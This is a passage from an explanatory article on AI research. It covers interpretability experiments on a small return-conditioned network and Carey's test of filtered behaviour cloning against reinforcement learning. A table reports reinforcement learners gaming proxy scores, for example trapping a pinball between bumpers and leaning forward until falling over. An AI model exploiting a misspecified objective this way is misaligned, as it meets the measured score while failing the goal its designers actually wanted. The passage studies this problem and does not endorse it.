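To trace these behaviours, they replaced the output of each part of the network, one at a time, with its average value. Disabling one of the network's two *attention heads*, which pass information between its inputs, made it walk into obstacles even when asked for a return of 0.9. Disabling the other made it enter the green square from above when asked for −1, but a different part kept it from entering from the left. The network seems to have learned simple rules that combine the requested return with what is in front of it.

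Some of the rules came from an accident in how the program encoded the grid. It represented an obstacle as 6 and the goal, a green square, as 8. Because these values were close, early versions of the network that learned to avoid obstacles also avoided the goal.

They found no sign of planning, but planning would not have helped this small network much. They describe the work as a proof of concept, for which they simplified the network to make it easier to study. They hoped to move on to mazes and other tasks where a model might learn something like search. Their result shows that a network can respond to a requested return without planning, but it is only weak evidence about larger models with more memory, which face tasks where planning would help more.

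### A test against reinforcement learning

Carey tested whether selecting from human behaviour avoids exploits that reinforcement learning finds. He trained policies on three tasks in which the measured score differs from the real goal, cloning only the best-scoring human recordings. The fraction he kept ranged from the top half to the top 1%. He compared these policies with plain cloning and with reinforcement learners trained on the measured score.

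| Task | Recordings | Measured score | What the reinforcement learner did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car to a finish line | 901 | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Make a one-legged robot hop forward | 3,835 | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Play pinball without trapping the ball | 380 | Points in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

In all three tasks, the reinforcement learner got a high measured score but did badly at the real goal, where filtered cloning did better. This supports the forum writers' main claim. The people who recorded these games played fairly normally, so even in their top-scoring games they used the exploit much less than the reinforcement learner did.

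The comparison with plain cloning was less encouraging. On the hopping task, cloning only the top 1% of recordings did much better than cloning all of them, but keeping larger fractions helped little. On driving and pinball, filtered cloning did somewhat worse than plain cloning. Carey had expected it to do best at pinball, the only one of the three tasks where his theory gives a guarantee. A lack of data may be one reason for these results, since the top 1% contains about 38 recordings of hopping, nine of driving and four of pinball.

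Carey tested filtered cloning, not a return-conditioned network, which could also have learned from the discarded recordings. Using those recordings might have helped on the two smaller datasets, but it wouldn't have corrected a misleading score. Imitating all the recordings, regardless of score, would have achieved the real goal better on those two tasks.
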